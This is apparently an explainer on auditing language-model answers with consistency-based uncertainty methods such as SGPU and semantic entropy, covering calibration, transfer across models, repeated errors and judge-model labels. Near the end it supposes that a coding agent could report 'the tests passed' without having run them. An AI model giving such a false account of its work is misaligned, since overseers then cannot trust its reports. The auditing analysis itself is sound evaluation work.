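A score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1 passes, because the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.65. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.75 and the case is unsafe.

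This rule may be too lenient for an audit. An earlier example had a latent mean of 2, a latent variance of 10 and a score of 0.71, based on very little evidence. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the probability, it is about 0.33 here and the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.88, so the rule accepts the score. To judge whether rejection is worthwhile, an auditor needs to know what share of cases the rule rejects and how much more accurate the rest are.

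Hoche and colleagues stress that the variance measures the classifier's uncertainty, not the language model's. Suppose a model gives 20 different answers to a question. The model is unsure, but the classifier may have been trained on hundreds of such sets, nearly all of them wrong, so it gives a low score with a low variance. If the 20 answers split 7–7–6 among three options, a pattern rare in the training data, the variance may be much higher even though the model is more consistent.

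### New models and new tasks

An auditor would like to train one classifier and use it on many AI systems. SGPU makes this possible in principle because its inputs have the same form for every model, whereas a probe depends on one model's activations. Hoche and colleagues trained a pooled version on several models and data sets, then tested it on two language models and two sets of text questions that were not in the pool, TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

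| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.752 | 0.286 |
| Semantic entropy from group sizes | 0.759 | 0.265 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.795 | 0.348 |
| Pooled SGPU | 0.796 | 0.268 |

The pooled version still ranked answers well, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 27 percentage points, so its scores can't be used as probabilities. Kernel language entropy ranked answers about as well without training on correctness labels.

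The same thing happened on a smaller scale when only the model changed and the task didn't. Hoche and colleagues trained SGPU on each of four vision-language models and tested it on the other three, using questions about images that require outside knowledge. AUROC was lower in all 12 transfers than when they trained and tested on the same model, but never by more than 0.05. ECE varied much more. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was 0.182 when the classifier had trained on the same model, 0.115 after training on a smaller Qwen model, and 0.274 after training on LLaVA. ECE improved in half of the 12 transfers and got worse in the other half, so the auditor can't predict which will happen.

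A classifier can still rank answers well on a new task when its scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose 90% of unanimous sets and 40% of evenly split sets are right on the training tasks, but only 60% and 10% are right on a new task. Agreement is just as useful for ranking, but every score is 30 percentage points too high.

The latent variance does not indicate this. With a perfect encoder, 20 matching answers produce the eigenvalues (20, 0, …, 0) whether the question is about geography or tax law. These eigenvalues are probably the most common input in the training set, so the variance will be low. The classifier can detect an unfamiliar pattern of agreement, but it has no information about the question's subject. Premise 4 therefore fails for this kind of input, for a different reason than with large representations.

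### Errors that every sample repeats

Consistency doesn't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, and more samples don't help because they all come from the same weights. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) formalizes this by dividing the total uncertainty over meanings into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Semantic entropy is only the aleatoric part, the spread of answers under one given model. The epistemic part depends on which other models would also be consistent with the training data, and it is very hard to estimate for networks with billions of parameters.

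An encoder can make a shared error look even more certain. In an example from *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (2026), 8 of 20 answers correctly referred to the film-making industry and 12 wrongly referred to filmmaking in the Indian subcontinent. With a perfect encoder, the largest eigenvalue would be 12, or 0.60 of the total. The actual share was 0.81, as if about 16 of the 20 answers agreed, because the right and wrong answers were so similar.

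Hoche and colleagues tested whether SGPU can catch such errors. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CIFAR-10 images, they found 4,058 sets in which the same answer appeared at least ten times. SGPU gave low confidence to 304 sets that were indeed wrong. They also report that its verdict was correct for 81.4% of the sets and that it trusted 84.4% of the right ones, which is enough to work out the remaining numbers approximately:

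| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,999 | 555 | 3,554 |
| Wrong | 200 | 304 | 504 |
| Total | 3,199 | 859 | 4,058 |

SGPU caught about 60% of the repeated errors. Of the sets it rated with high confidence, 94% were right, compared with 88% of all the sets. But it also gave low confidence to 555 right sets, nearly twice as many as the wrong ones it caught. Somebody who trusted every set would have been correct 88% of the time, while SGPU's classifications were correct 81% of the time. With these numbers, using SGPU makes sense only if trusting a wrong answer is at least about 1.8 times as bad as checking a right one.

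Some of these sets are also not very consistent. If ten of 20 answers match, the other ten may all disagree, and SGPU can use that disagreement. But every set of 20 identically worded answers has the same eigenvalues, so SGPU gives them all the same score and variance, whether the answer is right or wrong.

On the radiology questions, SGPU caught none of the repeated errors from LLaVA or the smaller Qwen model. The reported rates imply that about 40% of LLaVA's repeated answers were wrong, and about 30% of Qwen's. These samples are small, since the whole test set has 500 questions. The results are still a warning, because a medical user would care most about errors in which a model keeps giving the same wrong reading of an image.

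Repeated sampling is also less suited to claims about an AI's own conduct. If an auditor runs a coding agent 20 times, each run produces its own actions and log, so agreement between the final reports doesn't show that any one of them is true. The auditor could instead sample 20 reports from the same run. Disagreement among them would be a good reason to look at the log, but an agent could easily write "the tests passed" 20 times without having run them.

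### What the labels measure

The labels in these experiments come from language models. A judge model compares each of the 20 answers with a reference answer and replies yes or no, and the majority verdict becomes the label for the whole set. In the revised paper, a larger model judges the test sets, so the classifier isn't tested on verdicts from the same judge that labeled its training data.

Using different judges for training and testing is sensible, but it can add a calibration error beyond the effect of judging mistakes described earlier. If the training judge passes 75% of sets and the stricter test judge passes 65%, a classifier that has learned the training judge's labels perfectly will look ten percentage points overconfident. This may account for some of SGPU's average ECE of 0.115. An auditor could check by having people label a few hundred of the test sets.

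When a set of sampled answers is labeled by its majority, the classifier's score estimates the probability that most of the answers are right, not the probability that any particular answer is. Suppose 12 of the 20 answers to a question are right. The set is labeled "right", and a perfect classifier would give it a score close to 1, but a user who sees one of the answers at random has only a 60% chance of seeing a right one. To check a self-report, the developer should choose the answer that the user will see before sampling the others, and label that answer instead of the set.
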